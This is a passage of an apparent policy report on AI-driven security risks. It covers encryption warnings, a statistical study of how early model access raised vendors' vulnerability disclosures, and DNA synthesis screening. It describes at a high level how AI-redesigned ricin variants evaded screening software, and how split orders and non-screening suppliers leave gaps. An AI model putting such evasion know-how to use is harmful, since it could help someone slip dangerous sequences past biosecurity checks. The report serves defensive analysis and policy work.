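Critics of vague warnings worry that people will panic at early warnings and ignore later ones. There was evidence of such panic in December, when the agencies described weaknesses that posed no immediate, widespread threat, but the headline of Tangermann (2026), *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, made a much stronger claim. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, found experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to change their encryption quickly.

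In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) fears that organisations will rush the change without the years of planning and testing that preceded the year 2000 computer problem, and will take down important systems as a result. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, urged calm and called the change a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency, a distinction that would have been more useful in the original announcement.

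An operator need not believe every warning to respond sensibly. A measure is worth taking if

p × r × D > c

where p is the chance of an attack, r the share of the damage the measure prevents, D the damage and c the cost. Suppose an attack would cost a utility $2 million, and a warning raises the monthly chance from 0.1% to 0.5%. Turning off remote access prevents half the damage but costs $3,000 a month in extra site visits. The expected saving rises from $1,000 to $5,000, so the warning makes the measure worthwhile.

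Whether to replace the controllers for $500,000 depends on how long the danger will last. If new ones prevent 90% of the damage, they save $9,000 a month at the higher risk. That adds up to more than $1 million over ten years, but they would not recover their cost if the danger passed by the summer. An agency should therefore tell operators whether a danger will pass, as a single criminal campaign might, or will last, as a widely available hacking ability probably will. Temporary measures should come with an end date, because a utility that has kept its remote access off since April for no stated reason will be slow to turn it off the next time.

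The other objection is that warnings help attackers. In December the NSA told operators to find and remove several cryptographic methods that it does not approve for government use, without saying that anyone had broken them. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely respected cryptography library, inferred from the list that the secret discovery might be an attack with ordinary computers on common 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure much of the web. Schneier heard from a source that one such curve was "broken", though cryptographers use that word for weaknesses that may be far from practical to exploit. If outsiders could get this far in about two days, foreign intelligence services could too.

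Turning knowledge of a weakness into a working attack still takes much more work. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the findings and are strengthening safeguards so that their models do not help others develop such attacks. They also point out that laboratories outside the United States are doing this research. If another country finds the same weakness, staying silent will have protected nobody, and organisations will have spent the intervening months buying equipment that uses the old encryption.

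This reply is persuasive for encryption, where operators need to make the same change whichever old method is weak. It works less well for a flaw in one model of pump controller. If an agency names the product, attackers can point an AI model at it and may find the flaw within days, but without the name a utility cannot tell which machine to disconnect. For a flaw like this, the agency would do better to contact the affected operators privately, starting with those whose controllers anyone can reach from the internet.

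Secrecy caused problems in the encryption case too, because operators did not know what to change first. Prince advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected, while the NSA was suggesting larger RSA keys as a stopgap. Both may be sound advice, since larger keys can survive an attack that defeats smaller ones. But a community bank with an old payment system had to work out by itself how the two fit together.

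## Measured effects of early access on software security

Software makers publish the flaws they fix, so the effect of early access is easier to measure for them than the effect of a warning on a water utility's safety. In November 2026, Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, used these public records to estimate what Project Glasswing changed at the firms that first received Mythos Preview. His study is the most detailed evidence so far on what early access achieved, although it counts the flaws that companies published rather than the systems they made safe.

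### How the comparison works

Mosk used difference-in-differences, which compares the change at firms with access to the change at firms without it. The second change is an estimate of what would have happened anyway. A simple count before and after the launch would mislead, because other AI models also improved in 2026 and more people went looking for flaws. Comparing the two groups is fair only if their counts would otherwise have grown at the same rate.

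The firms with access are the 12 launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and makers of home routers. Anthropic has refused to serve companies under Chinese control since September 2025, so none of them could join later. It also bars Russian firms, but these publish few flaws internationally. Nine of them add only ten flaws to the data, and Mosk uses them only as a check.

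He combined the official list of CVEs with the American and Chinese national databases, which gave 177,104 vulnerabilities published between January 2024 and October 2026. His main comparison is between the six months before the launch and the six months after.

| Average disclosures a month | October 2025 to March 2026 | April to September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 13 partners | 29.2 | 115.5 | 4.0 times |
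| All 267 Chinese firms together | 157.2 | 192.7 | 1.2 times |

Dividing 4.0 by 1.2 suggests that access roughly tripled disclosures. These averages depend heavily on the biggest companies, however, so Mosk's main estimate gives every firm equal weight:

log(1 + N) = firm's usual level + effect of the month + β × access

N is the number of flaws a firm published that month, and access is 1 for a partner once it has the model and 0 otherwise. Adding 1 to N lets the formula handle months when a firm published no flaws. Mosk estimates β at 0.784. Since exp(0.784) ≈ 2.2, partners published about 2.2 times as many flaws as they would have without access. The estimate is imprecise because there were only 13 partners, and the true multiple could plausibly be from 1.4 to 3.4.

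A Poisson regression, a method designed for counts, gives more weight to firms that publish many flaws. It puts β at 1.136, a factor of about 3.1. This estimate is higher largely because of Google and Microsoft. Google published about 70 flaws a month before the launch and 671 a month from June to September, while Microsoft's monthly count rose from 100 to 592. The lower estimate is a better guide to the effect on a typical partner, and the Poisson estimate to the effect on the total number of flaws published.

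### What the partners found and fixed

The main estimate is that the average partner published about 36 extra flaws a month. High-impact flaws, those with above-average potential for damage, rose by about 150%. Flaws that an attacker can use over a network, without an account or any help from the victim, doubled. Flaws that require an understanding of the software to find, such as a missing permission check, rose about as much as memory errors, which AI finds most easily because they make a program crash.

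The usual time between reserving a CVE identifier and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22. If companies had simply been publishing old reports they had held back, that time should have grown.

The partners' own security teams found about four flaws a month per firm before access and 32 afterwards. That eightfold rise is the most direct sign that the model helped, but it accounts for only about a third of the increase in total disclosures. Reports from outsiders, who did not have Mythos Preview, rose from 18 a month to 54 and account for more of it. The remaining flaws have no named finder. Outside reports about Chinese products grew by only about a quarter, so the method counts the surge of outside interest in the partners' software as an effect of access, though it may have had other causes. Even so, the extra flaws that the partners' own teams found would alone have nearly doubled total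 disclosures.

The ratio of partners' disclosures to those of the Chinese firms was about 1.3 times its February level in the first month of access and 1.7 times in the second, and later reached almost three times that level. Partners therefore published most of the extra flaws after Fable 5's release ended their exclusive access. They had probably found some of these flaws before the release and were still repairing them.

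Mosk also checked whether the increase in discoveries slowed repairs, using records from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors. The records show when each vendor heard about a flaw and when it shipped a fix. Partners were no slower than other vendors, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions still took a median of one day after publication to pass fixes on to their users.

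These measures exclude unfixed flaws, as does Anthropic's two-week average for open-source repairs. Vendors can therefore keep their usual pace on outside reports while flaws they discover themselves pile up uncounted.

### Fewer attacks per flaw, but not fewer attacks

Publishing more flaws could have helped attackers by showing them where to look. Mosk matched the disclosures with lists of exploited flaws kept by CISA and VulnCheck. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the partners' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the share for Chinese firms.

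The number of exploited flaws did not change. Before and after the launch, the partners together published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. The share fell because the partners were publishing more flaws:

- Before the launch, they published about 343 flaws a month, and 6.5 out of 343 is 1.9%.
- In April and May they published about 675 a month, and 6.5 out of 675 is 1.0%.

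The lower share is therefore not evidence that early access prevented any attacks. If the partners had been finding flaws just before attackers could use them, the number of zero-days should have fallen, and so far it has not. It may be too early to tell. Before the launch, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used in those months. The partners also see only about four a month, so even a large fall would be hard to detect.

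The way people find flaws also lowers the share of zero-days. Defenders discover many zero-days only because they notice an attack, while attackers usually haven't exploited the flaws that defenders find by scanning code. Adding hundreds of flaws found by scanning therefore reduces the proportion of zero-days even if attackers behave as before.

The unchanged number does support the more modest conclusion that publishing so many flaws did not cause a surge in attacks on the partners' products. Attackers had ample opportunity, since a standard scoring system rated the new flaws just as likely to be exploited as the old ones, and the number with publicly available exploit code rose by about two thirds. Mosk's explanation is that attackers have limited time and choose the most rewarding targets.

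Both results are uncertain because the numbers are small. The count covers only flaws published by the end of May, and its margin of error ranges from about two thirds fewer exploited flaws to 38% more. As for the fall in the share, only eight Chinese flaws in the main comparison were exploited within three months, compared with 59 at the partners, and Mosk calls the decline suggestive, not established.

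### Where outside researchers went

Many independent researchers earn rewards for finding and reporting flaws in large companies' software. From April they had to compete with security teams that had a much better model. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who had reported flaws in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on the partners' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it, relative to researchers who had never worked on it. They also reported about two and a half times as many flaws in the software of other non-Chinese companies, and they were no more likely to stop work altogether.

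Researchers moving away from the partners' software could spread some of the benefit to companies without access. Those who had specialised in that software each reported only about one fewer flaw in it every two years, and some of the decline seems to have begun in 2025. Outside reports to the partners still tripled because newcomers more than replaced the researchers who moved away.

### How well the estimate holds up

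Anthropic chose partners that make some of the world's most widely used software, and these companies might have found more flaws in 2026 even without early access. Mosk tested this and other objections by changing the comparison.

| Version of the estimate | β | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate, against Chinese firms | 0.784 | 2.2 |
| Against Chinese and Russian firms | 0.785 | 2.2 |
| Allowing for a rising trend at the partners since 2024 | 0.687 | 2.0 |
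| Separating out the effect of Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.486 | 1.6 |
| Against 26 large non-Chinese firms, up to May | 0.339 | 1.4 |
| Pretending that the launch happened in April 2025 | −0.034 | 1.0 |

The pretend launch shows no effect, as it should, which is reassuring. Leaving out any single partner also makes little difference. But Chinese firms could not use any Anthropic model, including Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. When Mosk estimates that model's effect separately, the multiple for Mythos Preview falls to 1.6. That is probably too low, because the estimate for Opus 4.6 includes March, when partners were already using Mythos Preview.

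The Chinese firms are an imperfect match for Microsoft or Google. Two router makers, Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for more than 40% of the Chinese flaws in the main comparison. Chinese law also requires companies to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days and restricts sharing the details abroad. If the effect of these rules stayed constant, they would not distort the comparison, but tightening them after April would have made the partners look better than they were. Mosk found no sign of that. Chinese vendors published 62 of their own flaws per month after the launch, up from 46 before it, though outsiders cannot see flaws that the authorities kept out of every public database.

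Large non-Chinese companies such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel are more similar to the partners, but the multiple is only 1.4 when the partners are compared with them, and the evidence is weaker. Mosk had to end this comparison in May because any of these companies might have joined the programme in June. The effect relative to the Chinese firms was also small in April and May, so the short period may explain most of the difference between the two results.

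Some companies in the comparison group already had the model by then. Cloudflare was using Mythos Preview by mid-May, though this mistake hardly affects the result because Cloudflare published no flaws in April or May. Others may be among the 40 or so organisations that Anthropic gave access to at the launch without naming them. If access led any of them to publish more flaws, the comparison would understate its effect.

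The number of disclosures also doesn't measure how much safer the software became. If a program contains 1,000 undiscovered flaws, repairing 500 makes an attacker's search much harder, but if it contains 50,000, repairing 500 makes little difference. Mosk also has no data on when customers installed the fixes, so his results don't cover the installation period, which lasts 45 days for the hospital in the earlier example.

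### Evidence from Mozilla, Cloudflare and Epoch AI

Early access to a model can help a company fix many security flaws before the model's release if the company can both repair its software and deliver the update, as Mozilla did with Firefox. Mozilla's engineers first used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 22 security flaws, which they fixed in Firefox 148, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. They then found 271 more with an early version of Mythos Preview and shipped the fixes in Firefox 150 in April, at least 40 days before Fable 5's release.

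Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) rates 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. One flaw had been in the browser for 20 years. An attacker usually has to combine several flaws to take over a computer, even when one is rated high, because Firefox runs web pages in a restricted process that the attacker must escape. The model repeatedly tried to escape by a route researchers had used in the past, but failed because Mozilla had since redesigned that part of the browser.

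Firefox releases in April contained a total of 423 security fixes, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. The increase was due partly to Mythos Preview and partly to a system Mozilla had spent months building. The system gives an AI one part of the code to search, makes it demonstrate each flaw, and removes duplicates before engineers see the report. Mozilla built it with models already on sale, then switched to Mythos Preview when it got access. Other software makers could prepare in the same way, which would shorten finding and triage when a new model arrives.

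Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs using Mythos Preview, about 400 of them of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026) describes a search of more than 50 of its code repositories, in which around 50 AI agents usually worked at once on narrow tasks and a separate agent tried to disprove each finding. Other models found many of the same bugs when used in this setup, but they often stopped before showing whether an attacker could exploit them. Mythos Preview was better at combining minor bugs into a serious attack, which helped Cloudflare decide what to fix.

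Cloudflare says it fixed the flaws that needed action, but gives no figures for how long the fixes took. It also let the model write some patches, and a few of those fixed the original bug but broke something else. Some security teams now aim to install a patch within two hours of a flaw being published. Cloudflare warns that a company whose tests take a day can meet that target only by skipping them.

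The two companies also show how badly public records can undercount repairs. Mozilla groups flaws that its own staff find, so 316 bugs in Firefox 150 appear as three CVEs. Cloudflare's 2,000 bugs were in its own systems, and it published only about one CVE a month from June to September.

The public totals rose sharply even with such gaps. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) counted high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 notable organisations. In its updated count, Epoch AI (2026) found about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July, compared with a monthly record of about 490 before Mythos Preview. This count is not fully independent of Mosk's, because both use the same public list and at least eight of Mosk's 13 partners are among the 21 organisations. It also has no comparison group, and Epoch AI notes that some of the rise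 may come from greater interest in finding bugs.

### Attacks across all software in 2026

Data from the first half of 2026 fit Mosk's finding that exploited flaws did not rise with disclosures. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 newly exploited flaws across all vendors, 10% more than in the previous six months, while published CVEs grew by 45%. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, almost the same number as in earlier years. Cisco Talos (2026), the research team of a Glasswing partner, found that the number of known exploited flaws had grown by 13%.

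Garrity also looked at 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for other flaws. CyberScoop cautions that none of the main bug-hunting models was running for the whole half-year.

Later figures show more exploitation. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's threat researchers counted 141 exploited flaws between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, which makes the monthly rate about two thirds higher. The researchers attribute the rise mainly to attackers moving quickly against flaws that vendors had already disclosed, possibly by using AI to study patches, rather than to a surge in new zero-days. Garrity's data also suggest that attackers are moving faster. The median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

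Google's and Garrity's figures do not directly contradict each other, because Google uses a narrower count and includes two more months. Neither contradicts Mosk's count, which covers only the flaws that 13 firms published up to May. If Google's researchers are right about the cause, customers can remain exposed until they install the patches, even when vendors find and fix flaws early.

The number of exploited flaws can also stay steady while the flaws become more dangerous. Rapid7, a security company, found that 62% of the flaws exploited in the second quarter of 2026 required no action by the victim, such as clicking on a link, up from 53% a year earlier.

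### Why large firms repaired more than volunteers

These results look much better than those for other open-source software, where maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic reported. The difference is that Mozilla pays people to work on Firefox, which is also open source. More than 100 people contributed code to the security work, and the April releases contained about 14 fixes for each day of the month. Maintainers later made about three fixes a day across all the open-source projects to which Anthropic sent reports.

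A large company can also judge more easily how much a flaw in its software matters. When a flaw is in shared code, Cloudflare's system checks every Cloudflare program that uses the code to see whether an outside attacker could reach the flaw. A volunteer who maintains a library usually cannot see the private programs that depend on it, so they have to fix the flaw without knowing how much it matters, or spend time asking.

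The same contrast may also appear in Mosk's own data. The Linux Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, published about nine flaws per month before the launch and nine to ten per month from June to September, while Google's total rose almost tenfold. The foundation's count is small and covers only part of the software it supports, but the model alone did not produce a surge there.

Large companies may also have a backlog, but outsiders cannot see it. Anthropic publishes how many open-source flaws remain unpatched, but most of its partners publish nothing comparable about their own products. The partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May, and most were still unpublished. Mosk's main estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms he studied. The two figures cover different groups, and some of the 10,000 flaws were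 in internal systems, such as Cloudflare's, and may never receive a CVE. Still, the gap is wide enough that partners were probably finding flaws much faster than they could fix them.

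## Updating DNA synthesis screening

Screening DNA orders is the biological defence most like patching software. Laboratories that need a particular gene usually order it from a company that makes DNA, and software checks the order for dangerous sequences. If a new AI model can design a dangerous sequence that the software misses, the software's maker can write an update and send it to the DNA companies. In the best-documented case, a first fix took one to two weeks, but about nine months passed before the industry's consortium told all its members.

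### How a company checks an order

Most genes are instructions for building a protein, which is a chain of smaller units called amino acids. Their order determines the protein's shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does.

When an order arrives, screening software compares it with a database of sequences of concern, which are linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. According to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, the software checks both the DNA and the protein it encodes, since different DNA sequences can encode the same protein. If the match is close enough, a person reviews the order. Many matches are false alarms, because dangerous microbes share genes with harmless relatives.

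The company also checks who the customer is, whether the institution is genuine and whether the stated purpose makes sense, since a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus. The company then fills the order, refuses it or reports it to the authorities.

Some of these steps are much easier to change than others. The times below are rough estimates, except those for the matching software, which come from the case described in the next part.

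| Part of the system | Time to change | What holds it up |
|---|---|---|
| Database of dangerous sequences | Days | Experts have to agree on what is dangerous |
| Matching software | One to two weeks for a narrow fix, months for a broad one | Tests on many proteins, including harmless ones |
| Human review | Days to send more orders to reviewers, months to hire more | Few people have the right training |
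| Customer checks | Weeks to months | Companies have no agreed standard |
| DNA-making machines already in laboratories | Years | Owners have to replace or upgrade them |
| Software that predicts what a protein does | Unknown | The research is unfinished |

Even a quick update needs testing, because one that flags too many harmless orders can overwhelm the reviewers. Suppose a company receives 10,000 harmless orders and one dangerous one. If the software wrongly flags 1% of the harmless orders, reviewers have to look through 100 false alarms to find the dangerous order. If an update raises that rate to 3%, they have to look through 300 false alarms.

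The experts' task is harder because government lists of dangerous agents don't specify DNA sequences. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, a group of DNA makers, software developers and scientists, has categorised more than 1.1 million sequences to fill this gap, according to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026). (IFP is the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.)

Customer checks used to be the expensive part of screening. IFP cites a study in which a human check cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. A typical gene costs $70 to $210, so a human check could add 20% to the cost of a $70 order, while an AI-assisted one would add less than 2%.

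### The flaw that Microsoft found

In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann whether freely available AI tools could redesign a toxic protein so that screening would miss it. Wittmann generated thousands of versions of the toxin ricin, with different amino acids but a similar predicted shape. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this to rewording a sentence while keeping its meaning. Two large DNA makers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, ran the designs through their screening software, which did not detect them. The team did not have any of the sequences made, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*.

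Horvitz and Wittmann reported the flaw to a few trusted contacts, including biosecurity officials at the White House science office. One official called it the first zero-day in AI and biosecurity, although nobody is known to have exploited it. The pair then assembled a confidential response team that included the makers of several screening tools and was modelled on the teams that handle software emergencies. The team reasoned that anyone who could repeat the experiment within a few hours already knew enough to join.

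Wittmann said on a Microsoft Research podcast that the major screening tools had a fix within one or two weeks. But this fix had been tested only on ricin, so the team widened the test to 72 proteins. Sixty-two were toxins under export controls or of similar concern, and ten came from viruses. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports roughly 76,000 redesigned versions.

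Before the fixes, the tools caught nearly all the original proteins, but their results on the redesigned ones varied widely. Some tools flagged hardly any of the designs that seemed most likely to work. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues) reports that the tools caught an average of 97% of those designs after the fixes. However, the designs were rated likely to work based on computer predictions, so we can't tell for certain from the 97% figure which real proteins would have got through.

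The team then had to decide what to publish. Some experts thought that nobody could build defences without the details, while others feared that any details would help an attacker. The team withheld some details, and the peer reviewers at *Science* asked the team to restore them. As an eventual compromise, a non-profit called the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) controls access to the sensitive material. IBBIS sorts it into three tiers: the redesigned sequences, the same sequences with a record of which ones the tools caught, and the computer code. Applicants normally need a link to a recognised institution and a reason for asking. IBBIS tells rejected applicants why it turned them down, and they can reply.

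### A comparison with software disclosure

*Science* published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025) two years after the discovery. The process had similar stages to coordinated disclosure of a software flaw, but took much longer.

| Stage | Date | Months after discovery | Equivalent for a software flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Autumn 2023 | 0 | Finding |
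| First fix, for ricin | One or two weeks later | Less than 1 | First patch |
| Industry consortium told, with links to updated tools | About July 2024 | 9 | Release of the patch |
| First public paper | December 2024 | 14 | Advisory |
| Fuller paper in *Science* | 2 October 2025 | 24 | Technical details |

A software researcher who followed the common 90-day disclosure period would have published in early 2024, before the consortium's members had the broader fix. The longer wait was reasonable because attackers can learn less from a screening update than from a browser patch. A company can keep much of its screening software on its own servers, so outsiders can't compare the old and new versions. An attacker with a dangerous design also still has to get someone to make the DNA.

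Because of the secrecy, some DNA makers outside the team may have received the first fix from their software supplier without knowing what it was for, and others could have gone without it for months. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) has more than 40 members in ten countries. James Diggans, who chairs it and works for Twist, said that members welcomed the updates, but he did not say how many installed them.

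Deciding how to publish took most of the two years. Wittmann hopes that other teams can now avoid that delay by copying the IBBIS arrangement. The arrangement would not shorten the nine months that the team spent widening the test and improving the fixes before the consortium was told.

### Tests since the fix

Diggans wanted the study repeated every six months, because its AI tools were already two years old when *Science* published the results. In the closest follow-up so far, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested the repaired software. They checked whether four screening tools would still recognise the redesigned proteins if a customer ordered the DNA in pieces.

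A tool can fail by missing dangerous pieces or by flagging harmless ones. The researchers therefore scored each tool with Matthews correlation coefficient, which counts both kinds of error:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of dangerous and harmless sequences the tool labels correctly. FP is the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. A perfect tool scores 1 and guessing scores about 0. If a tool checks 100 dangerous and 100 harmless sequences, catches 97 of the dangerous ones and raises three false alarms, it scores 0.94. With the same 97 catches but 40 false alarms, it scores 0.61.

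Two of the four tools did well without changes. Of the other two, one missed too much and one raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better. These results are encouraging for screening split orders, but the researchers used only designs that at least three of the four tools had already caught when whole, so the test could not show how the tools handle pieces of designs they had missed. Several of the researchers also work for companies that make the tools. The designs came from the original study, so the results provide little evidence about newer AI models.

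Laboratory evidence suggests that the original danger was smaller than the computer results implied. In a separate experiment with harmless proteins, researchers found that the AI tools they tested may not be able to change a protein enough to evade updated screening while keeping it working. Wittmann and colleagues expect design tools to get closer to doing this as they improve.

The lasting solution would be software that predicts what a protein does, however unfamiliar its sequence. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes starting with toxins, which are the easiest case, and moving on to more complicated ways of causing disease. As of July 2026, no such system was ready for real orders. *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes a different approach by Google DeepMind. DeepMind's prototype, SynthID Bio, puts a hidden mark in proteins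 designed by an AI tool so that a DNA maker can recognise them. This could help with honest customers, but an attacker could choose a tool that adds no mark.

### What thirty days would have added

When Horvitz and Wittmann found the flaw in 2023, the AI tools were already free to download, so defenders had no usable lead time and could only hope that nobody else had found it.

Suppose the developers of those tools had given screening companies access 30 days before release. An invented but plausible schedule is three days to arrange access, five to generate and test designs, three to confirm the results, 14 to write the fix and five to install it. The narrow fix for ricin would then have been ready on the day of release, but the broader fix would have been about eight months late. A team that already had its members, agreements and test proteins in place could work much faster than the first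 one did, though nobody has yet measured how much faster.

A warning without access would still have helped a little. DNA makers could have sent more borderline orders to human reviewers and arranged for staff to install an update as soon as it arrived. But they could not have written the update, because they would not have known what the new designs looked like.

A month's notice from the big AI companies would also not cover many of the relevant tools. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS said that her search alerts bring up dozens of papers on AI and biology every week. Academic groups publish many protein design tools openly, and no government programme gives screeners an early look at them. Regularly testing the screening software against the best tools available would cover more of the risk than a 30-day exercise for each big release.

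### Who could test an unreleased model

The Microsoft study suggests a simple way to test screening against a model before its release. Microsoft generated the designs and the DNA companies ran them through their own software, so neither side had to hand over its system. An AI developer could do the same with an unreleased model:

1. A small team at the developer, or at a government laboratory, uses the model to redesign proteins from an agreed list.
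2. The screening companies run the designs, mixed with harmless sequences, through their current software.
3. The companies write fixes for what they missed.
4. The team tests the fixes on designs that the companies have not seen, to check that the software has not merely memorised the first set.

The fourth step matters because of what happened with ricin, where one successful fix could not show whether the tools would catch other proteins.

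The model's weights would stay with the developer, but the test would produce a list of designs that got through screening, which would also need to be kept secret. The team would need to store the list on isolated machines, limit who sees it and agree beforehand on when to delete it. Each screening company should receive only its own results, since a comparison of all the companies would show an attacker which one to order from.

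NIST is the obvious candidate to organise such tests in the United States. It houses CAISI, which already tests unreleased models, and under a new federal policy NIST will also test screening software and suppliers. It also has some experience with such work. Signature Science's *Inter-Tool Analysis of a NIST Dataset* compares several screening tools on one set of NIST sequences. Linking the two programmes would depend more on an agreement with the AI developers than on a new institution. But the threshold in Executive Order 14409 covers only cyber capabilities, so it would not trigger a test of a model that is dangerous only in biology.

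Outside the United States, or if NIST lacks the money, IBBIS could coordinate the work. It wants AI developers to have a way to tell screeners about a problem before publishing. As a non-profit, it cannot demand access to a model, so a developer would have to offer it voluntarily.

### Orders that no update can catch

An update helps only at companies that screen. IFP counts roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA, about five times the IGSC's membership. Some non-members also screen, but others do not. The strategy's lead writers work for Sentinel Bio, which funds screening projects. They had a short fragment of the Ebola virus genome delivered to a shared office and were asked no questions.

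They therefore think that AI-assisted evasion is not yet the most urgent problem. A criminal who can find a company that doesn't screen orders doesn't need to redesign a DNA sequence to evade screening. However, IFP acknowledges that nobody is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon.

A simplified version of IFP's own model shows how much coverage matters. Let c be the share of companies that screen and e the share of dangerous orders their software catches. If an attacker picks a company at random, the chance that an order succeeds is

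a = 1 − c × e

If the company refuses the order, there is a chance r that the refusal stops the attacker for good, because police investigate or the attacker gives up. Otherwise the attacker tries again. The chance of eventual success is

P = a / (a + r × (1 − a))

Suppose half of all companies screen, they catch 90% of the dangerous orders they receive, and r is 50%. The attacker then succeeds 71% of the time. A perfect software update, which raises e to 100%, lowers this only to 67%. Keeping the old software but raising the share of companies that screen to 80% lowers it to 44%. If nobody acts on refusals, so that r is zero, an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed.

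The model assumes that the attacker cannot tell which companies screen. IFP therefore advises against publishing a list of those that do. The new American policy calls for such a list, so that researchers know where they may buy. An attacker could use it to see which suppliers to avoid, although suppliers that aren't listed may also screen.

Split orders are a problem even when every company screens, because a single piece of DNA may look harmless and no company can see what the same customer has bought elsewhere. Some groups have begun work on a shared clearinghouse that could detect split orders, but companies would have to trust it with their customers' confidential designs.

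Benchtop synthesisers make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so the customer does not have to order it from a supplier. Manufacturers can build screening into new machines. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes a free system that works on them and keeps the user's sequences private. Adding screening to machines already sold is much harder. In June, IFP could not find anyone working full-time on making them secure.

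### The rules in late 2026

Screening began as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists built a poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Companies that screen pay for checks that mainly benefit others, and they may lose customers to competitors that don't screen.

A 2024 American framework required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screened their orders, but the government relied on the companies' own statements that they did so. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months after its deadline, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

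Under the new policy, anyone who spends federal life sciences money on synthetic DNA or a benchtop machine to make it must use an approved supplier. The supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of DNA, with NIST-verified software. It must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. If those records include the sequences, the supplier could rescreen old orders after a software update and find any it should have stopped. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that verified software has not approved, except during limited offline use. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The Department of Health and Human Services will keep the list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

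The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, ending in October 2027. That is more than 11 times the longest access period in Executive Order 14409, and many new models will come out before then. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays several biosecurity experts' reactions from a report in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will get the money for so much work in so little time. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes the policy but points out that someone could still split an order among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the policy does not cover benchtop machines already in use, although it encourages manufacturers to buy them back.

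Privately funded customers can still buy DNA from any supplier, whether or not it screens orders, and this is the largest gap. Bills in both houses of Congress would close it, and NTI wants lawmakers to merge them and pass the result early in the next Congress. The merged bill would also authorise NIST to test screening software against AI-designed sequences. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of American DNA companies in signing an open letter asking for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The DNA companies' support is unusual because they would have to pay for the checks, but a law would impose the same costs on their competitors.

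IFP reports that Britain has made mandatory screening a priority and that the EU's Biotech Act includes screening as a security measure. In June, however, IFP said that governments had yet to put mandates into practice. It cites British research estimating that mandatory screening brings society £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent, though any such figure depends heavily on a guess about how often someone would cause a pandemic without screening.

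American rules may lead foreign companies to screen orders before their own governments require it. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that companies abroad will adopt screening to keep access to the American market. IFP knows of at least one German company that bought better screening software under the 2024 framework because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. This pressure is weaker on companies that sell only at home, including some in China, where about a third of the world's makers of gene-length DNA are based.

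## Vaccines, disease surveillance and other slow biological defences

Screening can stop a dangerous DNA order, but once someone has released a pathogen, people depend on disease detection, tests, protective equipment and vaccines. Most of these take longer to prepare than any early access period has lasted so far, and scientists cannot finish designing a vaccine until they know which pathogen it must target.

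### How long each defence takes

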